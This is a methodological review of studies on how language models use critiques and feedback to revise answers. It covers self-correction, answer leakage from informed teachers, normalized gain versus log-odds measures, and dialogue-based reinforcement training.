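| "That line should be 3x − 12 = 18." | A correction | Replace the line and finish |
| "x is 10." | The answer | Copy it |

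Each step down the table leaves the student less to do, so the point at which it starts to succeed is a clue to what it couldn't do before. A student that succeeds after a bare verdict either found its own mistake or got lucky. We learn little from a failure at this step, since there was hardly any feedback to use. Failure after a full correction is more informative, because it means the student either didn't adopt the correct line or couldn't finish from it.

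*In-Place Feedback* compared critiques that only identified an error with critiques that also suggested a fix. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B started at 10.3%. After nine revisions it reached 15.9% with the error alone and 46.0% with a suggested fix. On hard mathematics problems, Gemma-3-4B rose from 49.2% to 67.0% with the error alone and to 82.8% with a fix. So Gemma could often work out the correction once the error had been identified, while Qwen usually needed the suggested fix to make progress.

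### Earlier work on self-correction

Researchers became interested in informed teachers partly because they were disappointed with models that criticize themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on oracle labels, meaning that the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Without those labels, the models tended not to improve and sometimes abandoned correct answers. Any experiment that ends at the first correct answer gives its student models the same help.

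In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that their models were poor at locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning but often recovered when the experimenters supplied the location. The models rewrote the faulty step and continued from there, so they never had to interpret a written critique.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied models that repair their own programs when those programs fail a test. They counted both first drafts and repairs against the model's budget. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, they compared its success rate with the chance that at least one of 20 fresh programs would pass. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the success rate with repair was 1.05 times that of fresh sampling. With two first drafts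 and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times.

Better critiques made repair more worthwhile. When GPT-4 wrote the critiques for GPT-3.5, the weaker model beat both fresh sampling and its own self-repair at every budget. Olausson and colleagues then had 16 people critique 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two per program, and sampled 25 repairs for each critique. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own critiques to 52.6% with the human ones. Seven of the 80 human critiques were obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The human critics almost never wrote code that the model could copy.

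GPT-4 did the repairs in both conditions, so its ability to use a critique was the same. Someone who saw only the 33.3% figure might have blamed that ability for failures caused by bad critiques. On competition-level problems, good critiques raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%, so most repairs still failed.

### Ten attempts with an informed teacher

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested how far models could get when the teacher knew the answer. The students, called solvers, were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). These models were strong in early 2025 but are now far behind the best. Each solver had up to ten attempts at a problem, and before every retry it saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

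The feedback came in three forms:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- a critique that the solver wrote itself after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution
- a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the same information

The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA) and two kinds of long multiplication. For the trivia questions, MMLU and MMLU Pro, the teacher had the final answer but no worked solution.

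A filter replaced the final answer with a placeholder wherever a critique stated it in full. On multiple-choice questions, it hid the letter of the correct option. On ordinary multiplication, it also hid the intermediate products, since the solver could have added them to get the answer.

Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than with a bare verdict. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more. But accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off below what Jiang and colleagues call target accuracy, the score a model would get if it fully used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below target on AIME, or roughly five to seven problems, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA.

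To find out why problems stayed unsolved, the researchers had o4-mini read the two Claude solvers' failed attempts on four of the tasks. It classified most failures as "feedback resistance", meaning the solver didn't incorporate clear and accurate feedback. The share ranged from 62.8% on MMLU Pro with extended thinking to 100% on AIME for both solvers. It attributed most of the remaining failures to poor feedback.

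The paper defines target accuracy in words and gives no formula, but it points to this analysis for the calculation. The most natural reconstruction is

target = final accuracy + resistance share × (1 − final accuracy)

If a model finished at 80% and the judge blamed resistance for 70% of its failures, its target would be 94%. If the target was calculated this way, the gap below it only restates the judge's labels and isn't separate evidence of resistance. A model would miss its target whenever the judge blamed resistance for even one failure.

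### What the resistance label covers

The judge chose from six labels, including one for a model that didn't follow the feedback and one for a problem too complicated for the model, such as mathematics beyond its training. The published results have only three categories, and the paper doesn't explain how the six labels map to them. Since every AIME failure counts as resistance, either the judge labeled none of those problems too complicated for Claude 3.7, or problems with that label were counted as resistance. In the two-step model, a student that understands a critique perfectly but can't carry out the solution would also look resistant.

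Human annotators agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, but they used the same categories, so their agreement doesn't solve this problem. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases. On GPQA, for example, Claude with extended thinking has 85.7% resistance and 14.3% poor feedback, as a six-to-one split of seven questions would give.

In the hexadecimal multiplication task, solvers multiply five-digit numbers in base 16, where the digits run from 0 to F. No model scored above 20% after ten attempts, even though the filter hid only the final addition and left the intermediate products visible. In the paper's example, 69837 × 17635, the last step is to add 30B86DD63 and 698370000. A solver that fails may have ignored the products, or it may be bad at adding in base 16. Giving it the same addition as a separate problem would show which explanation is right.

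In another example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critique told it to check which cereal came first but didn't name one. Scout chose wheat again, and Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance. But a model that lacks this fact can't get it from that advice.

However, the same example is also good evidence of resistance. The question had four options, and Scout had been told that its choice was wrong. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by the fourth attempt without knowing anything about farming. MMLU and GPQA questions have four options, and MMLU Pro questions have up to ten, so ten attempts are enough to score 100% on all three by elimination. Instead, the solvers often stuck to one or two options. Unless the grader misread an answer, a solver that left a question unsolved had failed to use even the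 bare verdict that its answers were wrong.

The team tried to force more variety, which raised accuracy but not to the target. Before each retry, they sampled 25 answers with more randomness than before, discarded any the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest. If none were left, they picked one of the 25 anyway. After a wrong first answer to a four-option question, only two other wrong options remain, so a question could stay unsolved only if at least seven of the nine retries produced no new option in 25 samples.

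This looks like resistance to changing an answer, but copying could have the same effect. The prompt contained every previous wrong answer, and the agents in *Feedback That Backfires* became more likely to repeat a failed call mainly because it was in their context.

Jiang and colleagues also tested and rejected several other causes:

- **Overconfidence.** The average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer predicted whether that answer was right, but was a poor guide to how much the model would improve.
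- **Familiarity.** Solvers were no more resistant on trivia questions about topics with more Wikipedia page views.
- **Complexity.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started lower, at 0.9% against 2.2%.
- **Particular questions.** Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one Llama model failed, all three failed only two. On AIME the overlap was larger, at 5 of 14.

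None of these tests rules out weak task ability as an explanation, and one follow-up hints at it. When Llama 3.3 answered each question 100 times without feedback, the questions it got right more often also had higher accuracy after feedback.

### When the student may be right

An example from Klissarov and colleagues' *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* shows how hard it is to recognize resistance in a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the leading-order behavior of a solution to a differential equation, meaning its largest term when z = x − t is very large. It answered −1/z and repeated this after each of two critiques. The paper presents this as a refusal to update despite precise corrections.

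In the second critique, the teacher noted that substituting −1/z into one side of the equation gives 1/z² − 2/z³ − 1/z⁴, and told the student to find a correction that cancels the middle term. But the equation requires only 1/z² on that side, so −1/z is already right to leading order, and a smaller correction wouldn't change the answer. The expected answer was a different solution, which approaches 1. The teacher had that solution but still misdiagnosed the mistake, and its critique gave the student no reason to change its answer. The student had good reason to keep its answer, unless the part of the question that the example omits rules out solutions that shrink to zero.

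### Leaked answers

An informed teacher's critique can also reveal the answer, in which case the student's gain mostly reflects copying. Three of the studies with informed teachers handled this risk as follows.

| Study | Safeguard or check | Reported leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | A filter hides the answer where a critique states it in full | No rate given |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Text matching and a model acting as judge look for a revealed solution | 0.3% of cases on average |
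| Cupiał and colleagues | A model acting as judge looks for confidential information that made the problem trivial | At most 5% of critiques |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The 5% is an upper bound across teachers and levels of access, but it comes from only one student, Gemma4-26B, on two of the four tasks. A filter for exact answers can also miss a critique that gives away every step except the last.

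Even a low leak rate can add up over many rounds. If 5% of critiques leak the answer, independently of one another, a student that receives nine critiques has a 37% chance of seeing at least one leak. At 0.3% per critique, the chance is under 3%. Weak students fail more often and therefore receive more critiques, so leaks would tend to inflate their scores and hide any advantage that larger models have.

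In another experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, four Gemma4 models served as students and as teachers, with the teachers either given the answers or not. On the BBEH Linguini language puzzles, giving the teacher the answer raised the students' accuracy within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On the ARC-AGI1 grid puzzles, accuracy rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%.

For the other two tasks, the comparison uses accuracy averaged over the ten attempts. On Omni-MATH, average accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and was about the same, 47.1%, when the teacher had a full worked solution. On Codeforces, where the teacher already received an error report, adding a correct program raised the average only slightly, from 54.7% to 55.6%.

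One explanation for the Linguini result is that uninformed teachers didn't know how to solve the puzzles, since even the best model in the main experiment averaged only about 14% on its first attempt. If so, some of the low Linguini gains in that experiment reflect the teachers' ignorance more than the students' inability to use advice. The finding that the choice of teacher explains little of the variation in gains would also be weaker, at least on this task, because none of the thirteen teachers knew most of the answers.

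Leaks could also explain the 27-point rise. Judging from the published averages, students in the informed condition received about six critiques per puzzle. At the maximum leak rate of 5%, that would be roughly 31 leaks per 100 puzzles, enough in principle to account for the whole rise. Leaks probably contributed much less, since 5% was the highest rate for any teacher, but the audit can't rule out the larger effect. Counting the puzzles that students solved immediately after a leak would settle the question.

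### Separating the correction from the message

Oracle feedback controls for what the teacher knows, but it doesn't separate three things the student must do: understand the critique, abandon the old answer and finish the problem. The experiments in *In-Place Feedback* partly separate them.

The cleanest setting is ZebraLogic, a collection of puzzles in which the student fills in a grid of houses and their occupants' names, drinks and hobbies. A program acts as the teacher, finding the wrong cells and stating the correct values, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". It can't misdiagnose the error, and the student needs no further knowledge to correct that cell. The program usually gave corrections for up to four cells per turn, but in an oracle test it gave them for every wrong cell.

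The researchers delivered these corrections in two ways. In the ordinary condition, the student received them as a message and wrote a new answer. In the other condition, GPT-5-mini edited the corrections into the student's previous answer and removed reasoning that depended on the mistakes. The student then continued from there. Even when the program corrected every wrong cell, accuracy improved faster with edits than with messages. Missing information can't explain the difference, because both conditions supplied the same correct values.

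In the four-cell version, students also failed to adopt some corrections that required only copying a value into a cell. Even with edits, they sometimes overwrote a corrected value when they returned to that cell later in their reasoning. Weak puzzle-solving alone does not easily explain these failures to take up or retain feedback.

The same study's two pairs of larger and smaller models allow a check on whether larger models handle messages better. The next table gives accuracy with edits minus accuracy with messages, in points, after four revisions. The ZebraLogic figures are from the four-cell version.

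| Student | MATH-hard | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.8 | 5.2 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the larger model's score drops less when it has to work from a message. A ceiling effect doesn't explain this on GPQA, since none of the four larger models scored above 60% in either condition. This is some of the better evidence that larger models are better at applying a critique, separately from being better at the task. However, it covers only two model families, and the GPQA version had just 126 questions.

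An edit also applies the correction for the student and removes faulty text that the student might copy. The researchers tried to separate these effects by sending the edited answer as a message while keeping the full conversation in view. On GPQA, after nine revisions, Gemma 3 4B reached 27.0% with ordinary messages, 51.6% when the message contained the edited answer, and 53.2% when it continued directly from the edit. Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from having another model apply the correction. On MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.2%, 85.8% and 92.8% in the same three conditions, so it benefited only when it could continue from the corrected text without the old conversation.

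## How to compare gains when models start from different scores

A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 20% can gain up to 80. Raw gain therefore puts models with high starting scores at a disadvantage, and it can make small models seem better at using feedback only because they had more left to fix. For this reason, Cupiał and colleagues also report normalized gain, which is the raw gain divided by the largest possible gain.

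Dividing a model's gain by its headroom, the distance from its starting score to a perfect score, gives 0.5 both for a model that goes from 90% to 95% and for one that goes from 20% to 60%. This comparison is fair if feedback corrects a fixed share of a model's errors, whatever its starting score. If feedback works in some other way, dividing by headroom introduces its own bias, as physics teachers discovered.

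### A measure from physics classrooms

Hake (1998) popularized normalized gain in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*. He wanted to know whether interactive teaching worked better than lectures, so he collected results from 62 introductory physics courses, whose 6,542 students had taken a test of mechanics concepts before and after being taught. But the classes' average starting scores ranged from 18% to 71%.

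Across the courses, raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting score, and the final score had one of +0.55, so raw gain favored classes that started low and the final score favored those that started high. Normalized gain had a correlation of only +0.02, which Hake took as a reason to use it as a rough measure of a course's effectiveness. By that measure, the 48 interactive courses averaged 0.48 and the 14 traditional ones averaged 0.23.

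The near-zero correlation held in those 62 courses, but the formula doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) studied 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and concluded that normalized gain favors groups with high starting scores. Among the earlier criticisms they review, Coletta and Phillips found that classes with higher starting scores tended to have higher normalized gains. Willoughby and Metz found that men seemed to learn more than women when measured by normalized gain, but not by any other measure they used. Marx and Cummings reported the opposite bias, toward low starting scores.

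Nissen and colleagues compare normalized gain with Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation of the students' scores. Cohen's d is harder to apply to a single language model, because there is no group of test-takers from which to calculate a standard deviation.

Hake's argument also doesn't apply to language models. He could favor a measure for being uncorrelated with starting scores because he was comparing courses and wanted to exclude differences in students' preparation. Studies of feedback and scale are meant to test whether stronger models use feedback better, so choosing a measure because it is uncorrelated with starting scores would assume the answer.

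### When revision spoils right answers

Normalized gain has a simple meaning only if a model never loses a right answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate two things that can happen in a revision. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right, and the critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If Acc1 and Acc2 are the accuracies before and after revision, then

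Acc2 = Acc1 × CL + (1 − Acc1) × CS

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Subtracting Acc1 from both sides and dividing by the headroom gives

normalized gain = CS − (1 − CL) × Acc1 / (1 − Acc1)

So normalized gain equals CS only when CL is 1 or the model starts with no right answers to lose. Otherwise, normalized gain includes a penalty for lost answers, which grows with the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 1 at a starting accuracy of 50% and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and fixes half its mistakes will still lose accuracy if it changes more than about 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

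Yang and colleagues measured both quantities by asking models the same question again without a critique. The table shows three of their results on the GSM8K word problems, with normalized gain added.

| Model | Before | After | CL | CS | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 48.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | −23% |

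The 70B Llama model is better than the 8B model at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, yet its normalized gain is lower because it started with many more right answers to lose. GPT-4 Turbo's normalized gain is well below zero, even though it fixed almost a quarter of its mistakes and kept nearly 97% of its right answers.

Yang and colleagues propose a different adjustment, the relative self-correction score. It places the final accuracy on a scale from Acc1², the chance that two independent attempts are both right, to 2 × Acc1 − Acc1², the chance that at least one is right. This score also puts the 8B model ahead of the 70B, at 0.67 to 0.62. It suits outside feedback poorly because a good critique can help more than a second independent attempt. A model that starts at 26% has an upper limit of 45% on this scale, but in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with real complaints,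 feedback raised Qwen3-8B from 26% to 53%.

In experiments that stop at the first right answer, such as those by Cupiał and colleagues, CL is 1 by design, so normalized gain is the share of initially wrong answers that the student eventually corrects. When nobody checks the answers between attempts, researchers should report CL and CS separately.

### Small denominators

Normalized gain becomes unstable as the starting score approaches 100%. On a test of 100 problems, fixing one more problem raises normalized gain by 0.02 for a model that starts at 50% and by 0.5 for one that starts at 98%. Using a larger test reduces this instability, but slowly. On 1,000 problems, a model that starts at 95% has only 50 failures. If it fixes half of them, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a model that starts at 40% and also fixes half of its failures.

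The normalized gain formula divides by zero when the starting score is exactly 100%. Cupiał and colleagues set the gain to 0 in that case, which gives a student that starts with a perfect score the same gain as one that fixes none of its mistakes. If students can also lose right answers, any drop from a perfect start has a normalized gain of minus infinity. Marx and Cummings pointed this out and proposed a version that runs from −1 to +1.

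*Mind the Gap*, in which Song and colleagues studied models that filter their own answers, uses a similar correction. The absolute gap is the accuracy that this filtering adds. A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one point, and its few mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap:

relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

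The table shows both gaps for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, when each model reasoned about its answers, scored them from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8. The fourth column shows a simpler calculation, the average gap divided by the average headroom.

| Model | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Average gap / average headroom | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 0.9% | 1.6% |
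| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 11.4% | 14.3% |

From 1.5B to 72B, the absolute gap shrinks a little, so the relative gap grows only because the headroom is smaller. That growth could still reflect a real improvement, because a model with fewer wrong answers has to filter out a larger share of them to get the same absolute gap.

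The last two columns differ because an average of ratios isn't the same as a ratio of averages. Averaging ratios gives extra weight to problems that a model nearly always solves, because their denominators are tiny. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 10% to 22% on one problem and lowers it from 90% to 80% on another. The average gap is +1 point, but the two ratios are +0.13 and −1, which average −0.43. Something similar happened with Qwen-2 1.5B on the sudoku puzzles, where its absolute gap was +0.04 points but its relative gap was −0.61%.

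In physics classes the choice of method rarely matters. Nissen and colleagues report that, according to both Hake and a later analysis by Bao, the two methods almost always agree within 5%. For Qwen-2 1.5B in the table above, however, one result is nearly twice the other. The published GSM8K results also seem to mix the two methods. When models checked answers by choosing between "Correct" and "Incorrect", the reported relative gaps match the simple division of averages to within rounding, even though the definition calls for the other method. It is therefore unsafe to compare relative gaps between different ways of checking.

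### One experiment on three scales

Even without lost answers or tiny denominators, it isn't obvious that headroom is the right thing to divide by. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds scale has no floor or ceiling, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A gain of 1 in log-odds raises a model's score from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The scale suits a theory in which ability and help add together and difficulty subtracts from them.

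The next table applies all three scales to the accuracy that Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash is the larger model.

| Errors | Model | Without → with feedback | Raw gain | Share of headroom | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% → 95.6% | 9.3 points | 68% | 1.24 |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% → 77.9% | 35.2 points | 61% | 1.55 |
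| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% → 89% | 19 points | 63% | 1.24 |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% → 53% | 27 points | 36% | 1.17 |

In both comparisons, the smaller model has the larger raw gain, but the larger model gains a greater share of its headroom. The smaller model has the larger log-odds gain on planted errors, while the larger model is slightly ahead on real complaints. The alternative figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors give 62% of headroom and a log-odds gain of 1.47, which leaves the order unchanged.

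Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when feedback helps one model more than another. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that a difference in the probability of a correct response matters only for what it shows about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. Researchers therefore have to specify how the probability depends on that quantity before they can interpret an interaction.

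*Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* (2023) applies this point to memory tests scored by the proportion of correct answers. Citing Loftus and a 2012 paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues, it warns that rescaling the scores can remove or create an interaction, unless the interaction is a crossover.

Comparing two models' starting and final scores shows whether the choice of measurement scale can change which one gained more. If one model starts no higher and finishes no lower than the other, its range of scores contains the other's, and it gained at least as much on every scale that preserves the order of scores. If neither range contains the other, some of these scales will show a larger gain for the first model and others a larger gain for the second. In the table above, the two models' ranges don't overlap in either setting, so the scores alone can't show which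 model benefited more.

The crossovers between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma4-31B pass this test, so Gemma gained more on any such scale. However, rescaling can't resolve the doubts about Gemma's first score.

Comparing models without a crossover requires a theory of what feedback does. Raw gain is appropriate if feedback adds a fixed number of solved problems, which can't hold near the ceiling. Normalized gain is appropriate if every failure has the same chance of being fixed, and log-odds if feedback adds a fixed amount to ability. If the log-odds theory is right, normalized gain will be biased toward models with high starting scores. In the example above, the same gain of 1 in log-odds closes 15% of the headroom for a model that starts at 10%, 46% for one that starts at 50%, and 61% for one that starts at 90%. This could be why Nissen and colleagues found a bias toward classes with high starting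 scores.

Comparing gains in log-odds can also mislead, because when some problems are harder than others, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds on every problem doesn't add the same amount to the log-odds of the overall score. The right way to test the theory that feedback adds a fixed amount on every problem is to fit it to the results on each problem.

The choice of scale also affects research on unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) gave an unlearned model a little of the deleted material and compared its speed of recovery with that of a model retrained without the material. For Qwen3.5-9B, the unlearned version started higher, at 0.61 against 0.48. Its average improvement during recovery was about 0.05 smaller in raw terms but about 0.10 larger as a share of headroom. Wu and Lim conclude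 that the unlearned version's apparent advantage depends on the measure. For their main unlearning scores, they report absolute gains alongside the ratios and advise against relying on ratios with negligible denominators.

### Qwen and Gemma students, rescaled

The choice of starting point can matter as much as the choice of scale. The next table rescales Cupiał and colleagues' Omni-MATH results for the four Qwen3.5 students, each paired with its best teacher. Normalized gain from the retry baseline is the feedback-specific gain divided by the share of problems the student still hadn't solved after ten attempts without critiques.

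| Student | First attempt | Retry baseline | Best teacher | Normalized gain from first attempt | Normalized gain from retry baseline | Log-odds gain from retry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6.6% | 22.3% | 41.6% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 4B | 11.1% | 40.0% | 65.4% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| 9B | 9.6% | 34.4% | 68.0% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| 27B | 13.5% | 61.7% | 72.5% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

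Normalized gain rises with every step up in model size when measured from the first attempt, which looks like a skill that grows with scale. But it rises only up to 9B when measured from the retry baseline, then falls by almost half, and the fall is even larger in log-odds. Most of the 27B model's gain came from retrying, but its low figure isn't good evidence that it uses critiques badly, because the critiques that helped it most were its own.

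The comparison between the 4B and 9B models is cleaner because both had Gemma4-26B as their best teacher, and the 9B model's range from starting score to final score contains the 4B model's. This holds whether we start from the first attempt or from the retry baseline, so the 9B model gained more on any scale. But the final scores are less than 3 points apart on 512 problems, so the difference could be noise.

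On the Codeforces programming problems, the Gemma students' raw feedback-specific gain falls with each increase in model size, but their normalized gain is highest for the largest model.

| Student | Retry baseline | Best teacher | Feedback-specific gain | Normalized gain from retry baseline | Log-odds gain from retry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | 59.0% | 77.0% | 18.0 points | 0.44 | 0.84 |
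| Gemma4-E4B | 66.8% | 80.3% | 13.5 points | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Gemma4-26B | 75.8% | 86.7% | 10.9 points | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma4-31B | 84.2% | 93.0% | 8.8 points | 0.56 | 0.91 |

A reader could use these four models' results to argue that the benefit of feedback shrinks with size, grows with size or hardly changes. The Qwen students' results on this task are just as ambiguous. The largest model has the highest normalized gain from the retry baseline, but the smallest has the highest log-odds gain. From smallest to largest, the normalized gains are 0.27, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.53, and the log-odds gains are 1.08, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.94.

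These results weaken the argument that the ability to use feedback does not grow with model size. The raw feedback-specific gains seemed to show that larger models often benefit less from critiques, but on Codeforces that conclusion depends on measuring gains in points rather than rescaling them. The rescaled gains don't establish that larger models are better at using feedback, because rescaling doesn't remove differences in the ability to execute a solution.

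### Strong models fail on harder problems

A strong model has usually solved the easy problems already, so its remaining failures are harder to fix than a weak model's. Dividing gains by headroom treats all unsolved problems as equally hard to fix.

Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. For any model, feedback fixes 50% of failures on easy problems and 20% of failures on hard ones. A weak model solves only 20 easy problems on its first attempt, so it fails 40 easy and 40 hard ones. Feedback fixes 20 easy failures and 8 hard ones, which is 28 out of 80, or 35%. A strong model solves all 60 easy problems on its first attempt and fails only the 40 hard ones. Feedback fixes 8 of these, or 20%.

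The two models respond to feedback in exactly the same way, yet the weak one has a much higher normalized gain. No formula based only on the overall scores can correct this, because those scores don't show which problems each model failed.

Real failures do seem to vary in this way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the CL and CS formula to many rounds. If right answers are never lost and every round fixes the same share of the remaining failures, accuracy after t rounds is

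accuracy after t rounds = 1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − starting accuracy)

If CS is constant, normalized gain is 1 − (1 − CS)^t, whatever the starting score. For the average scores in Cupiał and colleagues, this implies that the second attempt should contribute 12% to 14% of the total gain over ten attempts, but the actual share was 30% to 58%. Differences between students can't explain the mismatch, because a constant CS would give a share of only about 22% even for the student with the highest normalized gain on Codeforces. Students probably fix the easy failures first and are left with the hard ones, although formatting problems on the first attempt could also contribute.

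Two other experiments suggest that the mistakes stronger models still make are more difficult ones. When Song and colleagues had models filter one another's answers, the same checking model helped less as the model writing the answers became stronger. They attribute this to errors that are harder to detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix that error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it.

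This affects how we should read their results on real complaints. Of the 1,000 cases, Gemini fixed 215 only when it had feedback, and Qwen3-8B fixed 274. Without feedback they had failed about 300 and 740, so feedback rescued about 72% of Gemini's failures and 37% of Qwen's. If Gemini's failures were also harder on average, these percentages understate its advantage. (The same calculation doesn't work for the planted errors, because Qwen's 574 such cases out of 2,000 are fewer than the 700 or so that its published gain implies.)

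The best remedy is to compare models on the problems that both failed. In the hypothetical test, these are the 40 hard problems, and both models recover 20% of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing results by looking only at the errors that neither model fixed without feedback. Cupiał and colleagues could make it too, since their logs record which attempt solved each problem. The 9B and 27B Qwen students both failed at least 390 of the 512 Omni-MATH problems on their first attempts, so there would be plenty of data.

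Comparing models only on problems that both failed still requires a baseline for how often each model succeeds on a retry without feedback. A strong model may fail a problem that it usually solves, and it will often solve that problem on another attempt without any help. Testing each model several times before giving feedback, and keeping only the problems that both models fail every time, would remove most of these recoveries. It would also leave a smaller set of the hardest problems, on which feedback may do little for any model.

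## Can training improve feedback use without improving first attempts?

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their ability to use critiques. An experimenter can avoid that problem by training two copies of one model, the first to solve problems in a single attempt and the second to solve them in conversation with a teacher. If the copies then score the same on first attempts but the second improves more after feedback, the difference can't be due to size or developer, which the copies share.

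If training improved feedback use without improving first attempts, that would rule out the simplest base-capability view, on which first-attempt accuracy fixes how much a model gains from feedback. It wouldn't show that larger models gain more because of a separate ability to use feedback, since the usual gap between small and large models could still come from base capability.

### Turning problems into conversations

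In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov and colleagues turn ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations:

1. The student goes through the usual loop of attempts and hints, with a teacher that has the solution or the results of hidden tests but instructions not to reveal the answer.
2. A conversation that reaches a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any other conversation earns 0.
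3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's parameters to make rewarded conversations more likely.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, since all it needs is the extra information. The reward doesn't depend on whether the student followed the hints. Training therefore encourages attention to hints only to the extent that it leads to more correct answers, and equally encourages any other behavior that does.

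*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, whose five authors all worked on the first paper too, spells out the last step. For each problem, the student has eight conversations of up to four turns, and each conversation gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two of the eight succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the successful conversations more likely. (This ignores a discount of 0.7 per turn, which favors reaching the answer early.)

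### Level on first attempts, apart after feedback

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B through dialogue on problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 others. They also trained two controls on single attempts, one by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and one by reinforcement learning. Every model got hints from a teacher during the test. The controls matched the dialogue-trained model on first attempts, but its lead over them kept growing in later turns.

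A four-turn conversation contains more text than a single answer, so the dialogue-trained model may simply have had more practice. Cook and colleagues checked this with another control model, which made 32 single attempts at each training problem instead of eight. The two models did about equally well on the first attempt, but the control fell steadily behind over ten turns, even though the dialogue-trained model had trained on conversations of at most four. The two papers use the same model and the same kind of problems, so they are closer to one finding than two.

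The clearest figures come from a different test, in which a simulated user reveals a math problem one piece at a time. The table shows how Gemma did after each kind of training on Omni-MATH.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Worked solutions | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, single attempts | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
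| Reinforcement learning, conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

The two versions trained by reinforcement learning are level when they see the whole problem and 6 points apart when they don't.

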